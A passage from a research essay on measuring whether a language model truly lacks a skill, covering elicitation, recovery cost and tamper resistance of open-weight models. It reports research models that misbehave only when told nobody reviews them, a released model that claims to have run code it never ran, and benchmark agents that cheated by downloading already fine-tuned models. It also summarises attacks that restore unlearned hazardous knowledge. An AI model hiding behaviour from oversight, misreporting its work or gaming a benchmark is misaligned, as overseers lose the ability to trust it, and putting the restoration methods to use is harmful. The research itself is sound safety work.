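Donoway and colleagues also preview experiments on models with 1 to 14 billion weights. In one, they first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication in a particular notation, and then measured EDL on the target task. After this training, the task looked like elicitation instead of teaching, and the information needed fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is the most convincing kind of evidence for the measure, because the researchers knew the model already had the skill.

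*Bits That Count* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports the same contrast across arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Reaching comparable performance took orders of magnitude less information through elicitation than through teaching. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to reach a large fraction of a model's maximum performance.

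### How few weights it takes

Another way to separate eliciting a skill from teaching it is to limit how many of the model's weights can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Donoway et al., 2025) measures the performance gap between a pretrained model and the same model after full fine-tuning. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of that gap. Closing 95% of it required training thousands to tens of thousands of weights, still a tiny fraction of a model with billions.

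In experiments with controlled sets of facts, Allen-Zhu and Li (*Physics of Language Models*, 2025) found that language models store about 2 bits of knowledge per weight. At that rate, 100 weights hold 200 bits, or 25 bytes. Half the improvement on a reasoning task seems unlikely to fit in that space, so most of the skill was presumably in the weights that did not change. Some of the improvement may just come from learning the answer format, though, which takes very little information.

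Capacity arguments like this one are less reliable for multiple-choice tests, because the answers take up little space. Feng and colleagues make this point about an attack that raised an unlearned model's score on WMDP-Bio to nearly 55% by placing an optimised string of 100 tokens before each question. They calculate that the string could carry about 1,500 bits and that the correct answers amount to about 1,430, so the attack might have supplied the answers rather than uncovered them. That seems unlikely, because the attackers tuned the string on fewer than ten questions, but the bit count alone cannot rule it out.

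Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, used the limit on trainable weights as a test. They built five models that misbehaved only when their instructions said that nobody would review the responses. One of them would then fail to warn users of obvious dangers. Each model had a matching control without the hidden behaviour. Ten kinds of prompting attack failed to distinguish the models from their controls.

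The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on open examples of the behaviour while updating only 5% of the trainable weights. In every pair, the model with the hidden behaviour took it up faster.

The method also worked on a released model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code it has not run. When the researchers trained only 5% of the weights in a small add-on module, the model reached 64% of the level it reached when they trained the whole module. The figure was zero for two behaviours that an extensive search had failed to find in the model. This difference disappeared when the researchers trained too few of the weights or all of them.

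A test like this might have helped the blue team in the sandbagging game. But Kane and colleagues studied behaviours the models were already capable of, not missing skills. They also do not know how often their test gives a wrong answer.

### Skills that are partly there

The second view works only if a skill is either in the weights or not. Recent experiments suggest that many skills are somewhere in between. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained models on records of chess games but left out the training signal for replies to check. The replies remained in the training text, but training never corrected the models' predictions of them.

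One such model, with 64 million weights, had not learned that it must deal with a check. It gave almost half of its probability to moves that would have been legal only if the king were not in check, compared with 2% for a normally trained model. But it was good at choosing among legal replies. When there were at least two, its top choice matched the player's move 64% of the time, compared with 68% for the normally trained model and 30% for chance. Models trained only on games without any checks also came close to normally trained ones. Evidently, the models had learned from ordinary chess most of what they needed to choose a good reply.

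Once Marosi and Antal restored the missing signal, their chess models reached the target level with less than 1% of the tokens that an untrained model needed. Including the warm-up steps before the signal came back raises the figure to between 3% and 7.5%.

To test whether trained networks simply learn anything faster than untrained ones, the researchers also trained the models on a scrambled version of the rule, with the labels of the moves swapped around. Untrained models learned both versions at about the same rate. The chess models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the scrambled version, so much of the saving came from what they already knew about chess.

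A starker case involved a text notation for molecules. A model trained without the signal for closing a ring of atoms gave the correct symbol a probability of 0.0004. Two training steps after the signal returned, the probability was 0.36.

Nobody had taught these models the missing rule, but they learned it from so little data that the process looks more like elicitation than teaching. So a developer who never trained a model on a skill cannot infer that an attacker would have to teach the skill from scratch. Elicitation and teaching are better understood as two ends of a scale, and general progress in training moves a skill towards the elicitation end.

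### Bits and money

EDL can place a skill on that scale, but Donoway and colleagues stress that its value depends on the training procedure as well as the weights. If model A trained at a tenth of the speed, it might need about 30 examples to close its gap instead of 3. Its EDL would then be around 32 bits, even though the original model was the same.

Worse, two models that answer every question identically could have quite different EDLs if one had undergone a preparatory change like the one Rosati and colleagues made. A high EDL may mean that the skill is missing, that the training procedure was poor, or that someone has made the model hard to fine-tune. And since a better procedure might need fewer bits, a measured EDL does not establish the minimum that an attacker would have to supply, although the promise of such a firm lower limit is much of this view's appeal.

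The choice of test data also matters. Suppose one step of a process comes up in 1% of the test questions, and learning it lowers the loss on those questions by 1 bit. That adds only about 0.01 bits to the average improvement per question. If the process is dangerous and this was the step a novice could not manage, a model that had learned it would enable the novice to complete the process, even though its average loss had barely changed.

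Information missing from the weights may also be easy to supply from outside the model, as O'Brien and colleagues found with their filtered models. On the second view, such a model lacks the knowledge, but it could still be dangerous. Conversely, Deeb and Roger acknowledge that a model could be safe enough with the information still in its weights if that information were hard enough to extract.

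For a cost measure, the distinction is mainly useful for judging which cost estimates to trust. Feng and colleagues describe an unlearned model that scored 29.9% on WMDP-Bio. After fine-tuning on five examples of material that unlearning was supposed to leave alone, it scored 62.4%, against 64.4% before unlearning. Five such examples can hardly have taught the model so much biology. A tester who based an estimate on the cost of collecting and training on specialist papers would have greatly overestimated the cost of recovery, because the skill was latent and five examples were enough to restore most of the score. When a model has to be taught a skill, the cost of the necessary information is a more sensible basis for an estimate.

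But the number of bits doesn't tell us how much the examples cost to obtain. Model A needed only three, but if those have to be correct demonstrations of a task that few people can do, they may cost more than everything else combined. Model B needed a thousand, but they might all be in a textbook that anyone can download.

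## Third view: absence is measured by what it costs to restore the skill

On the third view, a model lacks a skill to the extent that restoring it is expensive, whether the money is spent on eliciting a latent ability or teaching a new one. A cost measure doesn't distinguish these two cases, but the measure Donoway and colleagues propose does.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, built models that behave alike but need different amounts of training to acquire a missing skill. They pretrained one small model on English and Korean text and another on the English text alone. Then they trained the first to copy the second's outputs in both languages until the difference was close to zero. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the first model learned it much faster than the English-only model. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same outputs,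 learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

### The definition

A skill's recovery cost is the least that an actor must spend, using any procedure open to them, to bring the model to the recovery threshold with a stated probability. The recovery threshold is the score on a stated test at which the skill counts as restored. In symbols:

cost(M, X) = min r(f), over all f in F for which P[S(f(M)) ≥ τ] ≥ p

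M is the model and X is the skill. F is the set of procedures available to the actor, and f is one of them. r(f) is what f uses, and f(M) is the resulting model with any prompts or tools. S is the score on the test for X, τ is the threshold and p is the probability.

"M lacks X" then becomes "M lacks X at budget B". The second claim is true if no procedure within B reaches the threshold with probability p or more.

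Most parts of this view come from earlier work. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) described an adversary who searches a family of procedures for the one that best adapts a model to a harmful task. They included a term for the compute needed to reach a given performance, and used the size of the family as a loose proxy for the adversary's resources. In *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), an earlier paper by Rosati with other colleagues, the defender sets the threshold at the most harm it will accept. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) comes closest to including a probability. It plots an attack's success rate against the compute used and finds the compute at which the rate reaches a chosen level.

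None of these papers combines these ideas into the full definition, which also adds the condition that the actor succeeds with probability p, the extension to several resources at once, and the wording "lacks X at budget B".

The definition includes a probability because the same procedure does not always require the same amount of training. Marosi and Antal twice trained a model with 7 billion weights without the signal for countries' capitals, then restored the signal at several points. From one of these points, the first model reached the target with 15% of the tokens that an untrained model needed, and the second needed 22%.

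Actors can also try again. Suppose a $100 attempt works one time in ten, attempts are independent, and the actor can tell when one has worked. The probability that at least one of ten attempts works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%, and reaching 90% takes 22 attempts, or $2,200. If that is the best procedure available, the model lacks the skill at a budget of $1,000 when the required probability of success, p, is 90%, but not when p is 50%. A claim of absence is therefore stronger when p is lower.

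Researchers also set the threshold for recovery in different places. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their filtered models until they matched an unfiltered one on medical text. In tests on whole subjects, such as the programming language Rust, Marosi and Antal recorded when a model had closed half and three-quarters of the gap. Matching the original takes longer, so it gives a more reassuring figure, but full recovery has no particular connection to danger, because a strong model may be dangerous well before that point and a weak one may be harmless even after it.

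### Five resources and their units

Researchers count data in examples or tokens. Henderson and colleagues turn this into a measure of how much a pretrained model helps an adversary who has only *n* examples:

head start(n) = max S(f(θ, Dₙ)) − max S(f(θʳ, Dₙ)), each maximum over all f in F

Dₙ is the set of examples, θ is the pretrained model's weights, and θʳ is a set of random weights. If the result is zero or less, the adversary gains nothing by starting from the pretrained model.

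The number of examples needed to restore a skill depends on what the examples show. Marosi and Antal took a chess model that had never seen a check and fine-tuned it on 3,072 replies to knight checks, which a player cannot block. On new knight checks, the probability the model gave to legal moves rose from 57% to 90%. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, that probability fell from 39% to 35%. The same number of blocking examples raised the probability in those positions to 89%.

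The usual units for compute are FLOP and chip-hours. Many papers count training steps instead, which is worse because the number of steps depends heavily on batch size. When Marosi and Antal cut the batch size to a quarter, their models needed 4.3 to 6.6 times as many steps but only 1.1 to 1.65 times as many tokens.

Compute figures often leave out the compute used to search for a good procedure. Henderson and colleagues let their adversary try 50 fine-tuning runs, so counting only the best run would miss most of the compute. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) compares ways of repairing small language models after removing some of their layers. One method used short pilot runs to plan the repair, and on two model families it improved the weakest skill more than other methods did with the same budget. But once the researchers counted the pilot runs, simply training for longer did as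 well or better on every family.

FLOP also don't measure how large a machine is needed. Henderson and colleagues note that people can adapt very large models on ordinary hardware by training small add-on modules. In Marosi and Antal's chess experiments, training only such modules or a single block of the network took 1.3 to 7.4 times as many tokens as training every weight. An actor with plenty of data and a cheap computer might accept using the extra tokens.

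Expertise is harder to measure. Henderson and colleagues list "talent" alongside compute and data, but define costs only for compute and data. A workable unit is person-hours at a stated level of skill, such as 40 hours from an engineer who has fine-tuned models before. This leaves out help from other people's work, since anyone who publishes working code saves the next person most of those hours. AI agents can also supply expertise. The essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, on open models and biological risk, calls engineering skill a fragile barrier when developers are trying to automate AI research. An actor may also need to know enough biology to tell whether the model's answers are right.

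The units for elicitation are person-hours, attempts, and the compute used to run the model. *Risk Under Pressure* averages the compute per prompt and stops counting at the first success. This measure suits an attacker who can recognise a success, but one who can't would have to keep spending compute or act on a wrong answer.

Elicitation costs also recur, whereas an actor pays for fine-tuning once and can copy the result. If fine-tuning cost $500 and elaborate prompting cost $2 a question, prompting would be cheaper only for fewer than 250 questions. Anyone setting a budget for elicitation therefore needs to state how much use it covers.

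Weight access is more a condition than a quantity. An actor may be able to send prompts, fine-tune the model through the developer's interface, or download the weights, and this access determines which procedures belong to F in the definition. The current access level does not indicate how long it will last. Henderson and colleagues point out that Meta restricted access to its early Llama model, but the weights leaked anyway.

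### Ranking models, and what dollars hide

With a single resource, a tester can always rank two models by how much of it each needs to restore the skill. With several, one model may need more data and the other more compute, and then neither is harder to restore overall. Actors can also substitute one resource for another, so even a single model has many minimal combinations. One model is clearly harder to restore than another only if every combination that is enough for the first is also enough for the second. This is a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs of models unranked.

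Treatments seem to differ in which costs they raise. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models were the most resistant in all but one case, and that adding circuit breaking to filtering gave stronger protection.

Converting expert time and compute into dollars makes any two models comparable, but the ranking then depends on prices. Suppose restoring a skill takes 100 expert hours and $50 of compute for one model, and 5 expert hours and $5,000 of compute for another. At $20 an hour, the first costs $2,050 and the second $5,100. At $100 an hour, the first costs $10,050 and the second $5,500. A student who works for free and a company that pays consultants would rank the models differently.

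Some resources have no useful price. A private collection of laboratory results may not be for sale, and hiring a virologist may alert the police. A dollar total also doesn't show whether the work takes a weekend or a year.

Even compute isn't simple to price. The essay on tamper resistance estimates that the 10,000 steps of fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $200. Scaling down the roughly 15,000 chip-hours of pretraining in proportion to the number of tokens gives 8 or 9 chip-hours, or about $25 at $3 per chip-hour. Fine-tuning is often less efficient than pretraining, so $200 isn't unreasonable, but the two estimates differ by a factor of eight. Both are for fine-tuning that didn't restore the skill in the filtered model, so neither is the price of restoring it.

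### Two recovery curves

A recovery curve plots a model's test performance against the resources used to restore the skill. Two invented models, again called A and B, both scored 65% on a four-option test before treatment and now score 25%, so each has lost 40 points.

For $100, A regains 90% of the lost performance and scores 61%. B regains only 40% for $100, which takes it to 41%, and needs $10,000 to regain 90%. Assume that these are the true minimum costs. With the threshold at 90% of the lost performance, the claims of absence come out as follows:

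| Claim | Against an actor with $1,000 | Against an actor with $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A lacks the skill | False | False |
| B lacks the skill | True | False |

Only one of the four claims holds, although the two models have identical scores, and that one also depends on where the threshold is. If recovering 40% of the lost performance were enough to be dangerous, B would have the skill at both budgets.

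It also depends on the assumption about minimum costs. A tester who had tried only $100 and $10,000 would not know whether B could have reached 90% for $900.

*TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) tests a model after every 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, for 500 steps. At each point it multiplies the model's error rate on WMDP-Bio by its accuracy on general tests. It then reduces the resulting curve to one number, the area under it. This number distinguishes a model that resists the fine-tuning for 400 steps from one that fails at step 50, even if both have the same score at step 500.

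However, the area does not show whether a model would recover a skill within a given training budget. A model that regains half its lost performance immediately and then stops improving has the same average as one that regains nothing for half the run and everything afterwards, but only the second reaches 90%. In Dahlgren and Muhamed's ranking, Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, came first, ahead of three models with special defences against tampering. The runs behind that ranking were also short, at no more than about 8 million tokens, compared with 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*.

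They also found that models did not change steadily during fine-tuning and sometimes recovered for a while. A recovery curve should therefore show the best score so far, because an actor can keep the best version.

### Where the idea came from

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) was the first paper to time relearning as a test of whether information was still in the weights. The researchers tried to make image classifiers forget some of their training data, including the pictures of one of ten celebrities. Training a classifier to do worse on that person's pictures raised its error on them to 100%, the same as for a classifier retrained without them. The researchers then trained their treated classifiers on the forgotten pictures again and counted how many passes through the data it took for the loss to fall to a fixed level. Classifiers treated with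 this simple method recovered quickly, which suggested that little information had been removed.

Later researchers refined the measure. According to *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, requiring a model to regain exactly its original accuracy can mislead, so one version allows a margin. This version is the Anamnesis Index, which *CovarNav* (2023) credits to Chundawat and colleagues. It divides the unlearned model's relearning time by that of a model trained from scratch without the forgotten data. The ideal value is 1. A much lower value suggests that information remains, and a much higher one shows that somebody has tampered with the model. Treating a high value as a fault makes sense for privacy, the original purpose of much unlearning research, but a developer worried about misuse would prefer 3 to 1 because the skill would take longer to relearn.

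Henderson and colleagues set out to make "self-destructing models", which would take so much data or compute to adapt to a harmful task that an adversary would rather start from scratch. In their one experiment, they trained a very small language model against simulated adversaries so that it could still identify people's professions from short biographies but would be hard to adapt to identifying their gender. Even in the best of 50 fine-tuning runs, an adversary did only about as well as when starting from random weights, however many examples they had. The experiment tested only how much data an adversary would need, and the researchers left compute for later work.

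*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* then distinguished strong resistance from weak resistance. A model has strong resistance if no amount of training takes it past the threshold, and weak resistance if getting there takes more training steps than the attacker can run. Weak resistance is very nearly the same as "M lacks X at budget B", with B counted in training steps.

The same paper also requires an immunised model to stay useful, resist harmful data that the defender has not seen and, ideally, still learn harmless tasks. Recovery cost alone does not measure these properties, so developers could give a dangerous skill a very high recovery cost by wrecking the whole model. The framework covers only supervised fine-tuning, and it assumes that attackers have enough data but cannot afford to train a model from scratch.

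Recent methods have mostly achieved the weak kind. The method in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) slows harmful fine-tuning without preventing it, and increasing the resistance somewhat reduces the model's overall performance. Mathematical guarantees exist for simpler cases. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026), for instance, proves limits on how far unlearning can delay relearning, but only if the loss has a single valley, which isn't true of language models.

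### Reasons to measure absence this way

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes between claims that a capability is completely absent, partially present and robustly present, and calls for research on how to define them. A recovery curve is one way to define them, and each point on the curve can count as a separate degree of presence.

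When models score near their floor, their scores barely predict how hard the skill is to restore. Marosi and Antal looked at 207 runs that started from such models and asked how often the lower-scoring model of a pair was harder to restore. The score ordered 53% of pairs correctly, hardly better than chance. A measure based on how well a normally trained model would do at the same stage of general progress ordered 85% correctly.

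Even a very large deficit can take little training to reverse. Rathi and Radford's most heavily filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) also measures the deficit in compute, and reports that its treated models kept only as much biology as ordinary training reaches with less than 5% of the compute. Both figures measure how much of the skill is left, which is separate from how much training it takes to restore it. Marosi and Antal report that fine-tuning on less than 0.2% of the pretraining tokens brought Rathi and Radford's filtered models back to the level of unfiltered ones.

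A claim with a budget is also easier to refute. If a developer says that a model lacks a skill at $10,000, anyone who restores it for $9,000 has refuted the claim, without needing a theory of what the weights contain. If the developer says only that the model failed thorough tests, it can always reply that the attacker went to unreasonable lengths. Even Jain and colleagues' careful definition of a relevant capability requires only that the fine-tuning data be much smaller than the pretraining data. Failing to restore the skill within the budget still proves much less than succeeding.

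Recovery cost also lets us compare very different treatments on one scale. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned an unlearned model and several filtered ones until each matched an untreated model. At their largest size, the unlearned model needed a thirteenth as many tokens as the most heavily filtered one, even though it started with a much higher loss. Comparing results across papers is harder. O'Brien and colleagues compared their attacks with earlier ones by the number of unique examples, steps, and steps multiplied by batch size, because no single unit covered them all.

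The same reasoning appears in an online discussion of how cheaply people can remove safety training from Meta's Llama 2. Gade, who worked on this, wanted to show that an attacker could "get to P efficiency with Q resources", so that developers could take that into account in their decisions.

### A matter of degree

The obvious objection is that anyone with enough resources can teach any model anything. Casper and colleagues make a similar point about undoing safeguards. The definition even applies to a network of random weights, since pretraining is one more way to give it a skill. If the budget is large enough, every model counts as having every skill that training can produce, and calling a skill "absent" only means that restoring it would take a lot of resources. That doesn't give a yes or no answer to someone who asks whether a model can help build a weapon.

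A stated budget makes a yes-or-no answer possible. B in the example above either lacks the skill at $1,000 or does not, and the answer changes at $10,000 because the budget is part of the question. Cryptographers accept the same kind of answer. Anyone can break an ordinary cipher by trying every key, and the cipher counts as secure if that would take more computation than any attacker could carry out. Cryptographers have better evidence for their figures, however, because people have tried for decades to break the main ciphers with less computation.

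The scale also has a natural reference point, the training needed to learn the skill from scratch. If restoring a skill takes as much training as teaching it to an untrained network, the model gives an attacker no help with that skill, which can fairly be called absent. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) gives a precise version of this test for simple linear models, requiring the harmful task to be harder to learn from the immunised model's output than from the raw data. Marosi and Antal's results suggest that filtering alone falls far short of this. Their 7-billion-weight model, trained on text with 97% of the usual Rust material removed, closed half the gap with about 2% of the tokens that the unfiltered model needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch.

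Part of the objection still holds. If the budget is below that reference point, someone has to choose the figure, and the choice depends on who might attack and how much they could spend. Testing the model can't determine either. A developer free to choose the budget could set it at $50 and truthfully report that B lacks the skill.

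## Fourth view: recovery costs fall too fast to support a safety claim

A sceptic can accept the definition of recovery cost and still deny that it is much use for safety. A developer measures the cost on one day, but anyone who downloads the weights can keep them for years while computing gets cheaper. The 2026 essay on tamper resistance that calls engineering skill a fragile barrier makes the fullest case for this view. It focuses on open-weight models and biological weapons.

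### The cost of starting from scratch

The essay begins with an upper limit on what any safeguard can achieve. An attacker who could train an equivalent model from scratch, with the dangerous material included, would never spend more than that training costs to restore the skill in a protected model, so making recovery more expensive than that adds no protection.

The useful limit may be lower still. Pretraining covers much text unrelated to weapons, and an attacker who fine-tunes needs only the relevant part. Marosi and Antal's results with Rust fit this guess.

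The cost of training from scratch is also falling. The essay uses two estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given performance by a factor of about 3 each year, and a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute each year. Together, these cut the cost of training by a factor of 4.2 each year. The essay treats 1.4 as the cautious figure and 4.2 as a central but uncertain one, because progress in algorithms comes in jumps.

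Its example is Evo 2, a model with 40 billion weights that predicts DNA sequences instead of words and cost about $10 million to train. At 1.4 times a year, training such a model would cost more than $100,000 for another thirteen years. At 4.2, the cost would drop below $100,000 in a little over three years and below $10,000 in just under five. (The essay gives slightly longer times, about four and six years.)

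The ceiling on recovery cost is much lower for smaller models. At $3 per chip-hour, pretraining one of the *Deep Ignorance* models cost about $45,000. At the faster rate, that falls to about $10,700 after one year and $600 after three. At that rate, no safeguard could keep the recovery cost for a model of that size above $10,000 for three years. For Evo 2, the ceiling would still be about $135,000 after three years, so this limit alone rules out few safety claims about large models.

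### Three years behind a $10,000 barrier

Suppose a developer wants restoring a skill to cost at least $10,000 for the next three years. The cost today then has to be

C = B × rᵗ

where B is the barrier, r is the factor by which costs fall each year and t is the number of years. At the slower rate, costs fall 1.4³ ≈ 2.7-fold, so the barrier has to start at about $27,000. At the faster rate, they fall 4.2³ ≈ 74-fold, and it has to start at about $740,000, which the essay rounds to $700,000. Measured from the essay's $200 estimate for *Deep Ignorance*, safeguards would have to improve about 140-fold at the slower rate and 3,700-fold at the faster one.

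That $200 is for models with about 7 billion weights, and larger models might cost more to restore. The essay assumes a power law:

C = C₀ × (N / N₀)ᵏ

C₀ is the recovery cost at a known size N₀, here 7 billion weights, and N is the size of the larger model. The exponent k sets how quickly the cost grows with size. The values of k needed to keep the $10,000 barrier for three years are as follows:

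| Cost today at 7 billion weights | 70 billion weights, costs fall 1.4× a year | 70 billion, 4.2× a year | 700 billion, 1.4× a year | 700 billion, 4.2× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| $1,000 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| $10,000 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

If k is 1, a model with ten times the weights has ten times the recovery cost. This would be the case if models of every size needed the same number of tokens, because computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. For k to be above 1, larger models would have to need more training text than small ones. The essay suggests they probably need less, because they learn more from each example and are better at working out missing knowledge from related material, but it leaves the value of k open.

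The arithmetic is sound, but 4.2 times a year is probably too high a rate for restoring a skill in a model that already exists. Someone fine-tuning a released model, unlike someone training a new one, can't choose its design or all of its training text, so only some advances in algorithms help. The right rate may well lie between the essay's two figures. At 2.5 times a year, for example, the barrier would have to start at about $156,000, which is still hundreds of times the $200 estimate.

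The essay also concedes that compute is only part of an attacker's costs. The other costs of producing a biological weapon may stop poor attackers before the cost of compute does, and anyone who can afford those other costs would hardly be deterred by another $10,000 for compute.

### Newer figures on prices

Even the cautious rate has not held lately. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in 2026 that the rental price of an H100 chip had risen 40% as demand for coding agents and open models soared. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives median hourly prices for October 2024 and November 2026. The price of chips first sold between 2020 and 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60, while that of older chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06, or by a factor of about 1.3 a year. The price of the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45, but the mix of chips on offer can change monthly, so that rise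 does not show that a given amount of computation costs more.

An attacker's compute bill could go up for part of a period as short as three years, although a shortage may pass and two years is a short time to judge a long trend by.

By contrast, Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, find that the cost of using AI to reach a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. Under the essay's formula, a barrier falling at that rate would have to start at about $22 million to end at $10,000.

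Epoch AI's 725-fold price drop is in the cost of having a model answer one test question, as Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* explains. That is the price of running a model somebody else has trained, whereas a recovery cost is the price of changing a particular model, so the figure doesn't belong in an argument about recovery costs. The drop is also between two different models. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents, but OpenAI had to pay to train it. Training the most advanced language models has become about 3.5 times more expensive each year since 2020, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*.

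The 13-fold rate is also an average over levels of performance whose prices fall at very different rates. When models first reach a level, its price falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, which slows to 4.7-fold after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition brings the price down. An attacker's fine-tuning bill includes no such premium. The earlier estimates collected in *The Price of Progress* (2025) vary even more, from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test, the level of performance and whether the researchers priced tokens or correct answers.

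The price of running models does affect two parts of the recovery cost: eliciting the capability by repeated prompting and using an AI agent to do the engineering.

### AI agents as engineers

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can fine-tune models without human help. Each agent had internet access and ten hours on one H100 chip to raise a pretrained model's score on a given test. The models had between 1.7 and 4 billion weights. The agent had to find its own data and write its own code. Renting the chip cost at most about $30 per attempt.

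In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 was training a model to write code when its first long run hit a time limit. The agent cut the amount of data, later found a missing file that had stopped the finished model from loading, and trained again. The model's score rose from 0% to 37%, and running the agent itself cost $4.62.

The untreated models averaged 7.5% across seven tests, and the best agent in March 2026 raised this to 23.2%. Much of that gain was shallow, because a few worked examples in the prompt alone raised the untreated models to 18.1%. The developers' own fine-tuned versions averaged 51.1%.

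By November, the agents were scoring well above what prompting could achieve. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 36.2% for an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports 39.0% for GLM-5.2, an open model, in a system that looks up training methods in the research literature and changes one part of the procedure at a time. In an ordinary coding tool, GLM-5.2 scored 31.7%, which was higher than every agent tested in March.

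The GLM-5.2 results matter most for misuse. A company that runs a closed model can block a customer who uses it to restore a dangerous skill in another model, but nobody can block an agent running on the attacker's own computer. Agents may also improve quickly at this work, since researchers have begun to train models for it. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a system that supplies practice tasks for this training.

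These agents worked on small models and on subjects with plenty of public data, and they could measure their progress with a test. Someone restoring a dangerous skill might have no suitable data and no way to check the model's answers. Agents also can't fully replace skilled staff. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report in which its staff tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from their own jobs, and none met the standard they expect of an employee.

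Still, a lack of routine fine-tuning skill is becoming a less reliable barrier. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that many users would lack the skill or the incentive to remove an open model's safeguards. They may still lack the incentive, but anyone who can run an agent can now get much of the skill. A developer who counts 40 hours of engineering at $100 an hour adds $4,000 to the stated recovery cost. For a small model and an ordinary subject, an agent might do that work overnight for the price of a restaurant meal.

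### When another model already has the skill

A high recovery cost protects nobody if the attacker can simply use a different model. What an attacker has to pay is the lowest recovery cost among all the models within reach:

cost(X) = min cost(M, X), over all available models M

Suppose restoring a skill costs $50,000 in one open model and $100 in another that is just as capable. An attacker will use the second model and pay $100, so the first developer's safeguard makes no difference. If the second developer then raises the cost of restoring the skill in its model to $20,000, the attacker has to pay $20,000, and the first safeguard starts to matter because without it the first model could be the cheaper option.

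Cheap ways to obtain a missing capability are likely to exist. Casper and colleagues report that attackers have consistently needed only dozens of fine-tuning steps to undo even the best defences added after pretraining. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) put open models only a few months behind closed ones. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the most advanced models by a year or less. The essay on tamper resistance argues that a single developer who declines to use a safeguard can defeat the purpose of everyone else's.

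The alternative may even be a copy of the same model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that modified versions of open models that no longer refuse requests are widely available. Once one person has recovered a capability and published the result, the recovery cost for everyone else is only that of a download. Some of the agents that Rank and colleagues tested cheated by downloading a model that someone else had already fine-tuned. Downloading such a model would be the obvious first step for an attacker.

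Developers have used the comparison with other models to justify releases. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned them for malicious tasks and concluded that they were not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that this baseline changes over time. Each release joins the baseline for the next one, so many small increases could add up to a large one even if no developer made a substantial difference.

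The models being compared also have to give an attacker the same help. A weak model that knows the relevant biology can't necessarily plan a project or work out why an experiment failed, so its existence doesn't make a safeguard on a much stronger model pointless. But attackers might combine the two by having the weaker model write the kind of passage that helped the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*.

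This objection applies to anyone who presents a recovery cost as a measure of how much safer the public is. It does not affect the narrower claim that a model lacks a skill at $50,000, which can be true whatever other developers have released. And if the model is the first open one strong enough to be dangerous, its safeguard may be the only one that matters for public safety.

### Buying time

The essay concludes that safeguards on open models can give people time to put other defences in place. By the same formula, each tenfold increase in recovery cost adds 6.8 years before the skill becomes affordable if costs fall by a factor of 1.4 a year, and 1.6 years if they fall by a factor of 4.2. Casper estimates that curating the training data improves resistance to tampering about tenfold, which would give this same delay if recovery cost also rose tenfold.

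The value of 1.6 years depends on which other protections are ready by then. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* recommends controls on the physical steps towards a weapon, such as DNA synthesis, specialised equipment and restricted materials. The value of these controls depends much less on how well any model resists tampering. A tenfold barrier would help a government a good deal if it could tighten those controls within eighteen months, but little if it needed a decade. Safeguards also take time to develop. If a new one takes two years and costs fall 4.2-fold a year, breaking it once it is ready will cost about an eighteenth of what it would have cost when development began.

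Falling recovery costs don't undermine a safety claim that has an end date. "This model lacks the skill at $10,000 until the end of 2028" can be true even if everyone expects the cost to reach $500 by 2032. Nobody can recall an open model when the date comes, so the date serves mainly as a deadline for other people to have their defences ready. By then, newer open models may have the skill anyway, in which case cheaper recovery from the old model adds little to the danger.

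The essay's argument shows that a safety claim about open weights needs a date. Even a dated claim may not hold for much more than a year for models as small as those in *Deep Ignorance*, if training from scratch really is getting 4.2 times cheaper each year.

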